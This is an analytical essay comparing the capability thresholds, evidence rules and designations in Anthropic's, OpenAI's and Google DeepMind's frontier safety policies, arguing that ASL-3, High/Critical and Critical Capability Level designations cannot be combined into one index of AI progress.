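# Why ASL-3, High and Critical Capability Level designations cannot be pooled into one index of AI progress

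## What the three developers designate, and what a progress index needs

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build some of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Each company publishes a safety policy that ties stronger safeguards to dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. When a model needs those safeguards, the company makes a designation, which is a public statement that the model has reached a level in the policy or that the company is treating it as if it had. Anthropic made one in May 2025, when it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. OpenAI made one in September 2026, when it placed a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

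A progress index is a single number, or a series of numbers over time, meant to show how capable frontier models are and how fast they improve. Designations have some advantages as data for an index. They are public, dated and few enough to view together, and they come from the developers, who know the models best and can test them before anybody else has access. But ASL-3, High, Critical and Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Level stand for different kinds of thing, so a chart of all three companies' levels over time would have no single quantity on its vertical axis.

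### The three policies

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and had replaced or amended it eight times by November 2026. The latest version, 3.4, is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Its central table lists four capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and one concerns the automation of research. For each threshold, Anthropic states what it plans to do itself and, separately, what it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. For known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, it plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections. These include automated filters that guard against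 dangerous use, controls on which trusted users may bypass the filters, rewards for people who find weaknesses, and security controls. ASL-3 therefore refers to a package of safeguards, and announcing it for a model means that Anthropic runs the model under them.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three domains of risk, called Tracked Categories: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability of an AI system to speed up AI research). Each domain has two levels. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Critical means that a model poses a meaningful risk of a new kind of route to such harm, one with no ready precedent. A designation names a model,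 a domain and a level. At High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys the model. At Critical, it also needs them during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August 2026 that a new version of the framework was on the way.

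Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and released version 3.1 in April 2026. The framework commits the company to detecting when a model reaches certain capability levels at any point in the model's life, having plans ready to reduce the risk when that happens, and involving outside parties where required or appropriate. The main levels are Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), each specific to one domain. A designation identifies a model and a particular CCL, and the plan for that level then applies. The framework also has two lesser markers below the CCLs. An alert threshold is a test result that indicates a model may be approaching a CCL, but not that it has reached one. A Tracked Capability Level, which the company added in some domains in April 2026, is itself a capability level, but less severe than a CCL.

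### The if-then design

The three policies share a basic design. Each requires specific responses when a model reaches a capability threshold that the developer set in advance. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls such protocols "if-then commitments". In its example, if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the developer adds stronger security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

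At OpenAI, staff write a threat model, an account of how a capability could lead to severe harm, and derive a threshold from it. They then run evaluations to check whether a model may have reached the threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards. OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

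Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, as it stood in May 2025, allowed the company to deploy a model in two cases. In the first, the model's capabilities were far enough from the thresholds for the ASL-2 Standard to remain appropriate. In the second, the model had passed a threshold, but the company had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and had confirmed through a further assessment that the model needed nothing stronger.

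This arrangement suits a developer that cannot foresee when a capability will arrive, since it can promise a response without promising a date. It is less useful for measuring progress, because a developer has reason to set a threshold where its present safeguards would stop being adequate, and those points need not be evenly spaced in ability. Anthropic met a version of this problem in March 2025, when it dropped an earlier commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below, because capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

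### What each label names

In the if-then design, ASL-3 is part of the "then". Since October 2024 Anthropic has used "ASL" for groups of technical and operational safeguards; before that, the term also covered models. A reader who knows only that a model runs under ASL-3 therefore knows its safeguards but can't tell which threshold led to them and can only guess at the risk. Under version 3.4, Anthropic plans ASL-3 protections for models that help with known chemical and biological weapons. For models that help create novel ones, it plans protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. Its plans for the other two thresholds contain no ASL number.

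High and Critical belong to the "if". They grade what a model can do, but only within a domain, so "a High model" is an incomplete description without the domain. What OpenAI requires at High also differs by domain. In biology and chemistry, it requires security controls and safeguards against misuse. In cybersecurity, it requires both, plus safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) for large-scale internal use. In self-improvement, it requires only the security controls.

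A CCL also belongs to the "if", but it is a single threshold, not a grade that recurs across domains. The word "Critical" in its name can mislead, because OpenAI uses it for the upper of two levels while Google DeepMind uses it in the name of every main threshold. A model that reaches a CCL has therefore not necessarily reached the equivalent of OpenAI's Critical. In the table of safety policies that Bengio and colleagues compiled, Meta's policy is to withhold a model at High and stop development at Critical, while Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds" for the points at which it will not deploy a model publicly without appropriate safeguards.

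OpenAI can release a model to the public after designating it Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the company's first designation at that level, for cybersecurity. Two days later, OpenAI released the same model, GPT-6 Astra, with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, and published *Safety overview* (2026) alongside it. The designation covered the model's capabilities and the measures they called for, and OpenAI decided separately whether to release it.

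Sometimes a developer declares a threshold met without attaching the declaration to any model, and a chart that plots models by level cannot show such a determination. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares two Anthropic documents from November 2026. In a filing with the US securities regulator, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of AI progress, based on the future models it expects and its overall rate of progress. In the technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, dated one day earlier, it said that it did not consider this model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner argues that both statements can be true, since the filing is about where the company expects its research to go and the report is about a single model. The policy allows this because the threshold covers a doubling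 of the pace that Anthropic has observed or expects.

Published comparisons of the three developers are more limited than such a chart. The table by Bengio and colleagues covers twelve developers and lists the risks in each one's policy, along with its "risk tiers or equivalent" and the safeguards attached to them. It does not assign models to tiers or provide a way to convert one company's tiers into another's. Bengio and colleagues conclude that the policies cover similar risks, with slight variations, and use different tiers. The words "or equivalent" matter because ASL-3 appears in the same column as High and Critical. The table describes ASL-3 as "substantially increased catastrophic misuse risk", although Anthropic by then defined the term by its safeguards, so a reader who took the column as one scale would misread ASL-3.

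An earlier *International AI Safety Report* update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all strengthened the safeguards on new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models might help people create biological weapons. It is sound to say this about all three companies, but neither their shared doubt nor their response to it shows how the models compare in ability.

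### What an index needs

In its simplest form a pooled index is a sum. Give each designation *i* a number *x*<sub>i</sub> for its level and a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> for its importance, and add up everything that the developers have announced by date *t*:

*I*(*t*) = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> *x*<sub>i</sub>

The index is a plain count of announcements if every *x* and every *w* is 1, and a score if *x* is 1 for High and 2 for Critical. Either is easy to calculate, but the result tracks capability only if the numbers meet five conditions. A consumer price index is a useful comparison because statisticians work carefully on each of these conditions.

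The numbers in an index must be amounts of a common quantity, as money is in a price index. In a pooled index of designations, an ASL-3 entry would stand for a set of safeguards, a High entry for a grade of ability in one domain, and a Critical Capability Level entry for reaching a particular capability threshold.

An index also needs one rule for recording an event. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical level, and in September it said the model did. Whoever builds the index must decide which of the two statements counts, then apply the same choice to companies that may only ever say they cannot rule a level out.

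To be pooled into one index, the designations must cover the same dangers, just as a price index must track the same basket of goods in every town. The developers' policies do not all cover the same dangers. Google DeepMind has included harmful manipulation, for example, which is not among OpenAI's three categories. A model cannot receive a designation in a domain where its developer has no threshold.

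A progress index needs stable definitions, because values from before a definition changes are not comparable with values from after it. Five of the nine versions of Anthropic's policy took effect in 2026.

Finally, addition must make sense on the scale, and on many familiar scales it does not. A restaurant might mark its curries mild, medium or hot. If one table orders two mediums and another orders a mild and a hot, scoring the dishes 1, 2 and 3 gives both tables an average of 2. But the menu gives only the order of spiciness, so scores of 1, 2 and 10 are equally valid, and they give the second table an average of 5.5 against the first table's 2. Scores of 1, 2 and 2.5 put the second table lower, at 1.75. A scale like this, with an order but no distances, is called ordinal, and sums and averages on it depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

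OpenAI's levels are ordinal within a domain. Critical in cybersecurity is above High in cybersecurity, but the definitions don't specify how far above. High capability widens an existing route to harm and Critical capability opens a new one, a difference that may not be a distance at all. The framework has no rule for ranking levels across domains, such as a High in biology against a High in self-improvement. Nor can ASL-3 be ranked against a CCL from another company, because ASL-3 is a list of protections and a CCL is a level of capability.

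## What each threshold measures: help with weapons and the speed of AI research

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all set thresholds for help with biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. Their designations are most likely to measure the same thing in these two areas. A weapons threshold describes uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's ability to do something harmful, compared with a stated baseline. To apply one, a developer has to decide who the person is, what kind of weapon is involved, what the person could have done without the model, and how much harm would follow. If two thresholds differ on even one of these points, the same model can meet one and not the other.

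### The weapons thresholds, part by part

The table breaks down five thresholds from version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, the second version of OpenAI's, and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The first three rows are the thresholds usually proposed as equivalent, and the last two mainly concern new kinds of weapon. "CBRN" stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

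| Threshold | Who gets help | With what | Compared with | How much harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Creating or obtaining, and deploying, chemical or biological weapons | No baseline given | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages"; no number |
| OpenAI, High | Novices: anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | Severe harm: thousands killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
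| Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | CBRN attacks in "reference scenarios"; known or novel | A world without generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale"; no number |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team that lacks a world-leading specialist | Novel chemical or biological weapons, from design to release | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19, or worse |
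| OpenAI, Critical | An expert; or nobody, if the model works alone | A highly dangerous novel threat; or, working alone, a regulated or novel biological one | No baseline given | Potentially millions of deaths |

The lower thresholds of OpenAI and Anthropic describe almost the same kind of person, defined by knowledge, while Google DeepMind classifies people by their resources. Knowledge and money often go together, but a rich group with no scientists is a novice by OpenAI's definition and may have too much money to count as low- or medium-resourced for Google DeepMind. A doctoral student in microbiology with no money would be low-resourced but not a novice.

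The tasks also differ. OpenAI's High threshold covers helping a novice create the threat, whereas Anthropic's wording also includes deploying it. On a strict reading, a model that is useful only in the laboratory could meet OpenAI's threshold but not Anthropic's. Anthropic does not seem to read its own text that strictly. In its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.1, it described the lower threshold as the ability to help someone with a basic technical background "synthesize a known weapon", with no mention of deployment. That paraphrase is very close to OpenAI's High. Anyone comparing the two companies therefore has to decide whether to treat the policy's wording or the paraphrase as Anthropic's actual threshold.

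The amounts of harm are hard to compare because only OpenAI gives numbers at the lower level. The glossary in Google DeepMind's framework doesn't define "severe", and Anthropic doesn't quantify "catastrophic damages". Anthropic's policy does explain a related term, "catastrophic risk", but its examples are existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems, which are far worse than the few thousand deaths that would be enough under OpenAI's framework. California's SB 53 uses different figures again. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), it counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over a billion dollars in damage.

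The harms are more similar at the upper level. OpenAI refers to millions of deaths and compares the weapon to a Class A agent, the most dangerous category that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses for possible bioterrorism. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as its comparison. The tests differ in what the model has to do. In OpenAI's first test for Critical, the model helps an expert develop something new. In Anthropic's test, the model takes the place of one of the few hundred specialists in the world whom a team would otherwise have to recruit. The team already has millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from leading programs. A model might assist a world-class specialist very well but still be a poor replacement for one.

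A model meets OpenAI's second test for Critical if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a regulated biological threat without human intervention. The threat does not have to be novel. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind has a threshold specifically for this kind of autonomy.

### Baselines of 2021, 2023 and no generative AI

Uplift is a difference, so its size depends on the starting point. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Those tools include some generative AI, since language models such as OpenAI's GPT-3 were already on sale, but probably none that would have helped the novice much. Google DeepMind's baseline for all its misuse thresholds is a world without generative AI. Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold concerns work that would otherwise require a rare specialist,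 and a footnote gives a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as an example of what "otherwise" means.

By 2023 the best models included GPT-4. OpenAI and Google DeepMind count any help that a malicious team could have got from GPT-4 as uplift, but Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold treats it as part of the starting point. In an index, the same model could therefore be credited with more uplift under OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's definitions than under Anthropic's.

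Google DeepMind's baseline also changes over time, while the other two are fixed. Laboratory equipment, databases and ordinary software keep improving, so a person without generative AI can do more in 2026 than in 2021. If a model's abilities stayed the same, its uplift over that person would shrink each year. It is also unclear what the imaginary world contains. The framework gives no rule for including or excluding software that predicts or designs proteins, which is a borderline case.

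Two of the five thresholds, OpenAI's Critical and Anthropic's lower threshold, don't state a baseline. For Critical, one can use 2021, because OpenAI tracks a category of risk only if the harm would not be possible with existing tools, and it gives the tools of 2021 as an example. Anthropic's lower threshold has no similar reference point, so the assessor must choose what to compare the model's help with when judging whether it would "significantly help."

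Researchers cannot recreate the conditions of 2021 for a control group, so they usually give one group a model and the control group weaker tools. Anterola and colleagues describe a 2024 study by the research organization RAND in which the control group had only the internet. The study found no statistically significant difference in how viable the two groups' attack plans were. Anterola and colleagues also report that in Anthropic's own trials, participants with Claude Opus 4 scored 1.82 times as high as the control group on their written protocols, and those with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high. Anthropic had set a ratio of 2 as its signal in advance. The second trial would have passed that ratio if its control group had scored just 2 percent lower. They warn that the samples are small and the results lack confidence intervals, so the figures are uncertain. But even a perfectly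 measured ratio would depend on which tools the control group could use.

### One model, different verdicts

Suppose that a developer tests a new model and finds that it can coach a biology graduate in making a known, regulated pathogen. Connected to a robotic laboratory, it can also do the whole job alone. It can't design a new pathogen, and it gives no help with spreading one. Few novices own a robotic laboratory, so for most of them the coaching is what matters. Invented figures for a novice's chance of making the pathogen might look like this:

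| What the novice has | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| The tools of 2021 | 2% |
| Today's tools, without generative AI | 4% |
| The best AI models of 2023 | 8% |
| The new model | 10% |

The model crosses OpenAI's High threshold because an increase from 2 to 10 percent is surely "meaningful counterfactual assistance". It also crosses the Critical threshold because it can complete the synthesis of a regulated threat without a human.

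The same model does not meet Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold, because it cannot design anything new. Whether it meets the non-novel threshold depends on two choices that Anthropic's text leaves open. The first is whether helping to make a weapon is enough if the model does not help to deploy it. The second is which baseline to use. The model's help is a fivefold improvement over the tools of 2021, but compared with the best models of 2023 it is an improvement from 8 to 10 percent, which many people would hesitate to call significant. An assessor who reads the text strictly could place the model below both of Anthropic's thresholds, even though it has reached OpenAI's highest level.

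For Google DeepMind the chance of making the pathogen is only part of the calculation, because its threshold refers to expected harm. Anterola and colleagues calculate the risk of a biological attack as

Risk = *N* × *P* × *H*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds from beginning to end, and *H* is the number of casualties if it does. *P* is itself a product, since the attacker has to get through every stage. Suppose there is one attempt a year, a successful attack would kill 5,000 people, and someone who has made the pathogen has a 1 percent chance of spreading it. Without generative AI, the expected toll is 1 × (0.04 × 0.01) × 5,000, or 2 deaths a year. With the new model it's 5.

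Whether 3 additional expected deaths a year count as "additional expected harm at severe scale" depends on how one reads the phrase. The model crosses the threshold if the phrase means more expected harm from severe attacks, since it has more than doubled the risk of an attack that kills thousands. It falls far short of it if the increase in expected harm must itself be severe. Neither I nor anyone building an index can tell from the wording which reading is correct.

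### How far the shared wording helps

The lower thresholds overlap, which is the best argument for treating them as one. Anterola and colleagues match all three to a single scenario, in which a novice with basic scientific training makes a known agent by following published methods. They read Google DeepMind's "low to medium resourced actors" as people of similar expertise, and conclude that common ground is easier to find here than in other areas. I think that is right, though incomplete. All three companies are plainly worried about amateurs with a capable AI assistant.

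The overlap gives much less support to a shared scale. Anterola and colleagues themselves call the convergence "only textual". They point out that Anthropic, in its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, found it hard to be confident whether a model passes even the lower threshold. To describe the degree of help, Anthropic uses "significantly", OpenAI uses "meaningful" and Google DeepMind uses only "uplift". None of the companies quantifies its term, so two assessors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether its help was significant.

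Google DeepMind's current framework makes the match even less certain. Anterola and colleagues worked from version 3.0, in which CBRN uplift level 1 was the only threshold for these weapons. Version 3.1 keeps that threshold's wording but adds a Tracked Capability Level below it, for the same low- to medium-resourced actors and for attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "severe", so a reader can't tell which of the two levels corresponds to OpenAI's High. An attack that killed 2,000 people would be severe by OpenAI's definition. If Google DeepMind would call it significant but not severe, the counterpart of High is the new lower level, and an index that counted only Critical Capability Levels would record Google DeepMind's models late.

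In May 2025, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold, and in August OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, both as a precaution. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached CBRN uplift level 1. Gemini 3 Pro may have been less helpful to a novice than the other two models. Google DeepMind may also have used a stricter definition of severe harm, or wanted firmer evidence before making a designation. The three announcements fit any of these explanations, so they cannot be used to rank the models, despite the thresholds' shared wording.

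At the upper level, Anterola and colleagues pair Anthropic's novel-weapons threshold with OpenAI's Critical threshold, on the grounds that both involve expert-level help or autonomous capability. They find no published equivalent at Google DeepMind.

### Replacing researchers

The thresholds for automated AI research measure either a model's ability to do the work of research staff or the speed at which a company's AI is improving. They involve no attacker or weapon. All three companies have at least one threshold or test of each kind, though OpenAI measures speed only at its upper level.

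A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement when its impact equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. One of the two tests for Critical requires much more, a "superhuman research-scientist agent". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an essay from May 2026, objects that the framework gives no benchmark or method for recognizing such an agent. It also argues that the test would come too late, because a model meets it only when it already does AI research better than the best humans.

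Anthropic's staffing test is whether its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. Google DeepMind's counterpart, ML R&D automation level 1, requires the ability to fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google that focuses on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost. The tests differ in how much extra cost they allow and which researchers they cover. An AI workforce that could do everything the human researchers do for three times the money would meet Anthropic's test but not Google DeepMind's. One of comparable cost that could replace every team working on capabilities, but not the scientists who study safety, would meet only Google DeepMind's.

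A developer might reach OpenAI's High long before either of these. Giving every researcher an assistant adds labor, but progress may not increase in proportion, because experiments still have to wait for the same computer chips. Anthropic makes this distinction in a footnote to its threshold, where it says that doubling the inputs to research "does not necessarily double the rate of progress". A chart that placed OpenAI's High next to Anthropic's research threshold would therefore compare an amount of help with complete replacement.

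Anthropic's reports on individual models refer to both kinds of measure. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers. It reported that Claude Mythos 5's capabilities were well below those of the company's human engineers and on the expected trendline of improvement.

### The speed of progress

Under OpenAI's other test for Critical, a model must cause a generational improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024. It must also sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of the faster time, which implies about 20 weeks in 2024.

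Anthropic's threshold is also met if the company observes or expects double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities and automated research could plausibly account for much of the increase. In its policy's example, computing power and algorithms together normally improve by a factor of 9 in a year, so doubling the rate means a factor of about 81, or two years' normal progress. Google DeepMind's ML R&D acceleration level 1 applies when a model has contributed to AI progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". The company doesn't say how much acceleration is substantial, or which years the historical rates cover.

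These tests of research speed measure companies more than models. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come from systems of models built into researchers' workflows rather than from a model alone. The same model could double the pace of research at a company with plenty of chips but barely change it at one with few.

Each company also measures acceleration against its own past rate of progress. Suppose company A's models gained 10 points on a common test in 2024, and company B's gained 20. If both now gain 40 points a year, A has quadrupled its pace and B has doubled its pace. Only A would cross a threshold set at three times the old rate, because it used to be slower, even though both companies are now improving at the same speed.

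### Five times the pace for three months, or twice the pace for a year

Anterola and colleagues argue that OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests of speed can amount to the same thing. They interpret OpenAI's "several months" as three, apply Anthropic's doubling to a full year, and assume that both companies have the same baseline rate, *r*<sub>0</sub>. They then calculate how much progress each test implies beyond the baseline. If progress runs at *k* times the baseline rate for *T* years, then

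extra progress = (*k* − 1) × *T*, in years of baseline progress

This comes to one extra year for both Anthropic, (2 − 1) × 1, and OpenAI, (5 − 1) × ¼.

The result holds whether capability grows linearly or exponentially. In the exponential case, capability after a time *T* at rate *r* is its starting value multiplied by *e*<sup>*rT*</sup>, so the ratio of accelerated to normal capability is *e*<sup>(*r* − *r*<sub>0</sub>)*T*</sup>. This equals *e*<sup>*r*<sub>0</sub></sup> for both tests. With Anthropic's figure of a ninefold improvement in a normal year, doubling the rate for a year multiplies capability by 81, which is 9 times the normal result. Five times the rate for three months multiplies it by about 15.6, compared with about 1.73 in a normal quarter, so the ratio is again 9.

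The algebra is correct, but it compares the total extra progress in only two cases. A threshold has to sort every case into met or not met, and the two tests sort some cases differently. For example, a steady threefold rate for a year produces two extra years of progress, twice the amount in the derivation, and meets the doubling test but not the fivefold one.

| Pace over a year, relative to the baseline | Extra progress | Double the rate over the year? | Five times the rate for three months? |
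|---|---|---|---|
| Twice, throughout | 1 year | Yes | No |
| Three times, throughout | 2 years | Yes | No |
| Five times for three months, then normal | 1 year | Yes, exactly | Yes |
| Five times for three months, then half | 7.5 months | No | Yes |

Even the steady doubling from the derivation fails OpenAI's test. The last row shows the opposite disagreement. A short burst meets OpenAI's test as Anterola and colleagues interpret it, but the slowdown afterwards pulls the year's average below double. OpenAI's word "sustainably" might exclude such a burst, though the framework doesn't explain the word.

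The gap between the two rates matters in practice, because a measured increase has already fallen between them. Anterola and colleagues used scores that Anthropic had published on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a composite that places many models on one scale from their results on overlapping benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 161 134 days later, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. The rate from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been about 16.4 points a year, so the later rate was 2.66 times the earlier one, which is more than double but far less than fivefold. This doesn't show that Anthropic had met its own threshold, which also requires that automation plausibly explains much of the increase.

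The equivalence also depends on what "several" means. The May 2026 essay on OpenAI's threshold takes it to mean six months. At five times the baseline rate, six months yield two and a half years of progress (the essay says roughly three), which is two years more than the baseline rate would yield. On that reading, OpenAI's test implies twice as much extra progress as Anthropic's. The essay adds that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or a way to tell when two improvements are equivalent, so the "five" in the test has no agreed unit.

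Google DeepMind's wording fits the proposed equivalence only because it is so vague. Anterola and colleagues call it compatible with a fivefold rate, since "substantially accelerating" has no fixed meaning, but it is equally compatible with a 1.5-fold rate.

### The derivation under Anthropic's current policy

Anterola and colleagues quoted version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, although version 3.4 had taken effect twelve days before the date on their paper. Their derivation combines that text with a baseline from version 3.0, the average pace of progress from 2018 to 2024. In version 3.0, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of progress at that pace into one. By version 3.1, Anthropic had replaced that baseline with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI.

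Version 3.4 changes the comparison again. Progress must now be double the expected rate and also double the fastest rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models, in both cases without significant AI contributions to research. The faster of the two rates sets the bar. If that rate equals OpenAI's 2024 baseline, the derivation still works. If it is higher by a factor *a*, Anthropic's test requires 2*a* times the 2024 rate, and OpenAI's fivefold pace needs

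*m* = 3 × (2*a* − 1) months

to produce as much extra progress as a year at Anthropic's rate. For *a* = 1.5, that is six months instead of three. The steady threefold year would then meet Anthropic's test with nothing to spare, and for any larger *a* it would fail both tests.

The one-year period is an assumption under either version. Anthropic's footnote uses a year to explain what double the rate means, but the policy doesn't require the faster pace to last that long. Expected progress is also enough to meet Anthropic's threshold, while OpenAI's test of speed has no such provision.

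The new wording brings the companies closer in one respect. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools, but the tools kept it steady. Progress would then be twice as fast as expected without them, which was enough to meet the first condition in version 3.2. Anthropic explains in the notes to version 3.4 that it would not consider the threshold crossed in this case, because a steady pace gives little reason to expect further acceleration. OpenAI and Google DeepMind would not consider their thresholds crossed either, since both compare progress with its past pace.

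## How much evidence triggers a designation

Two developers could adopt the same threshold, test equally capable models and still make their designations months apart. Besides a threshold, which describes an ability, each developer needs an evidence rule, which sets how sure it must be that a model has or lacks that ability. The rule matters because tests of dangerous capabilities are indirect. Developers cannot let novices make weapons to find out whether a model helps them, so they use substitutes, such as questions about failed laboratory procedures and simulated break-ins, and then judge what the scores imply.

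### Where each developer puts the doubt

The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect on May 14, 2025 put the burden of proof on the claim that a model was below a threshold. Staff first checked whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. One sign was a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines training compute with improvements in algorithms. Another was the passage of six months, during which better fine-tuning and prompting methods would have accumulated.

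The full assessment required staff to map the most likely routes to harm, run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, try to draw those skills out of versions without safety training, and forecast how the scores might improve before the next round. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decided whether the report showed that the model was far enough below the threshold. If it didn't, Anthropic would act as though the model had crossed it and add the ASL-3 safeguards.

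"Far enough" included a margin for what other people might get the model to do after it was released or stolen. A model could therefore be below the threshold without being cleared. In a footnote, Anthropic allowed for "a substantial period" when models were not demonstrably close to a threshold but the company could not rule out the risk. It accepted simpler evidence for its two research thresholds, treating a model as safely below both if it could not yet handle a wide range of software tasks lasting two to eight hours.

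OpenAI starts with automated tests that it calls scalable evaluations. Each has an indicative threshold, a score chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Staff test a version of the model that almost never refuses, using its strongest settings, and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do in the world. The Safety Advisory Group can then find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve probing by experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators.

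OpenAI does not decide designations by test scores alone. If every result is below its indicative threshold, the group may conclude that the model is not High or Critical. Otherwise it weighs the results with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests are. OpenAI calls this "holistic judgment" and attaches no level of confidence to it, so a reader of the framework cannot tell whether a 20 percent chance that a model is High would be enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, notes that the framework also does not describe the tests in detail. OpenAI's past decisions are therefore the best guide to how much evidence it requires.

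Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" before the first public release of a new frontier model, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities. It sets its alert thresholds low enough to warn that a model may reach a Critical Capability Level (CCL) before the next assessment. Specialists then judge whether the model has reached the CCL itself. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), this judgment includes a safety margin for the limits of the tests and of the company's accounts of how harm could happen. If the specialists cannot rule it out, the company records the model as "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and adds protections accordingly.

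As written, Google DeepMind's rule and Anthropic's 2025 rule default to the same decision when there is doubt, but neither company gives a number for how much doubt is too much. At all three companies, outside testers supply evidence and the developer decides.

### The wording of an announcement

Developers describe their findings in four main ways, which commit them to different things.

| Wording | What it tells a reader about the model | Example |
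|---|---|---|
| "Alert threshold met" | A test score passed a warning mark | Gemini 3 Pro, cybersecurity, November 2025 |
| "Cannot rule out" | The developer lacks good enough evidence that the model is below the threshold | Astra, cybersecurity, August 7, 2026 |
| "Treated as" | The developer applies the safeguards for the level, whether or not the model has the capability | ChatGPT agent, biology, July 2025 |
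| "Meets" or "reaches" | The developer believes that the model has the capability | Astra, cybersecurity, September 1, 2026 |

"Cannot rule out" describes the state of the evidence, and a developer could say it after running very few tests. "Treated as" describes what the developer is doing, so these phrases should not be read as a scale of increasing model capability.

OpenAI also uses the terms loosely. In the summary of findings in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), it writes that Astra "reaches" High in biology, but a few paragraphs later it writes that it is "treating" Astra as High as a precaution. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was treating new releases of GPT-5.6 as High in both cybersecurity and biology, while its first announcement about Astra that month described GPT-5.6 Sol as "assessed at" High in cybersecurity. Someone who sorted announcements by their wording could put the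 same finding in two categories.

### Biology in 2025

Anthropic activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not establish that the model was well below the lower weapons threshold. Anterola and colleagues cite an uplift ratio of 1.82, which is below the ratio of 2 that Anthropic uses as a signal. The result therefore does not show that the model had crossed the threshold, but it is too close to 2 to show that the model was well below it. Anthropic expressed similar doubt eleven months later in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7.

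OpenAI's first High designation in biology came in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. (*GPT Agent Is Standing By* quotes the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak confirming that it was the first.) OpenAI stated that it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The test results were mixed:

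- On 108 questions about correcting faulty laboratory protocols, ChatGPT agent did better than OpenAI's earlier models but worse than the median of 19 scientists with doctorates, who scored 42 percent.
- On questions about tacit knowledge, the kind that people pick up by doing laboratory work, it beat the 63 percent that marks the 80th percentile of experts. It did not beat the 80 percent that the experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question.
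- On virology troubleshooting, it scored no higher than earlier models, all of which beat the average human score of 40 percent.
- SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave it ten very hard questions that called for searching the literature. It answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's o3. Like o3, it failed SecureBio's hard virology questions.

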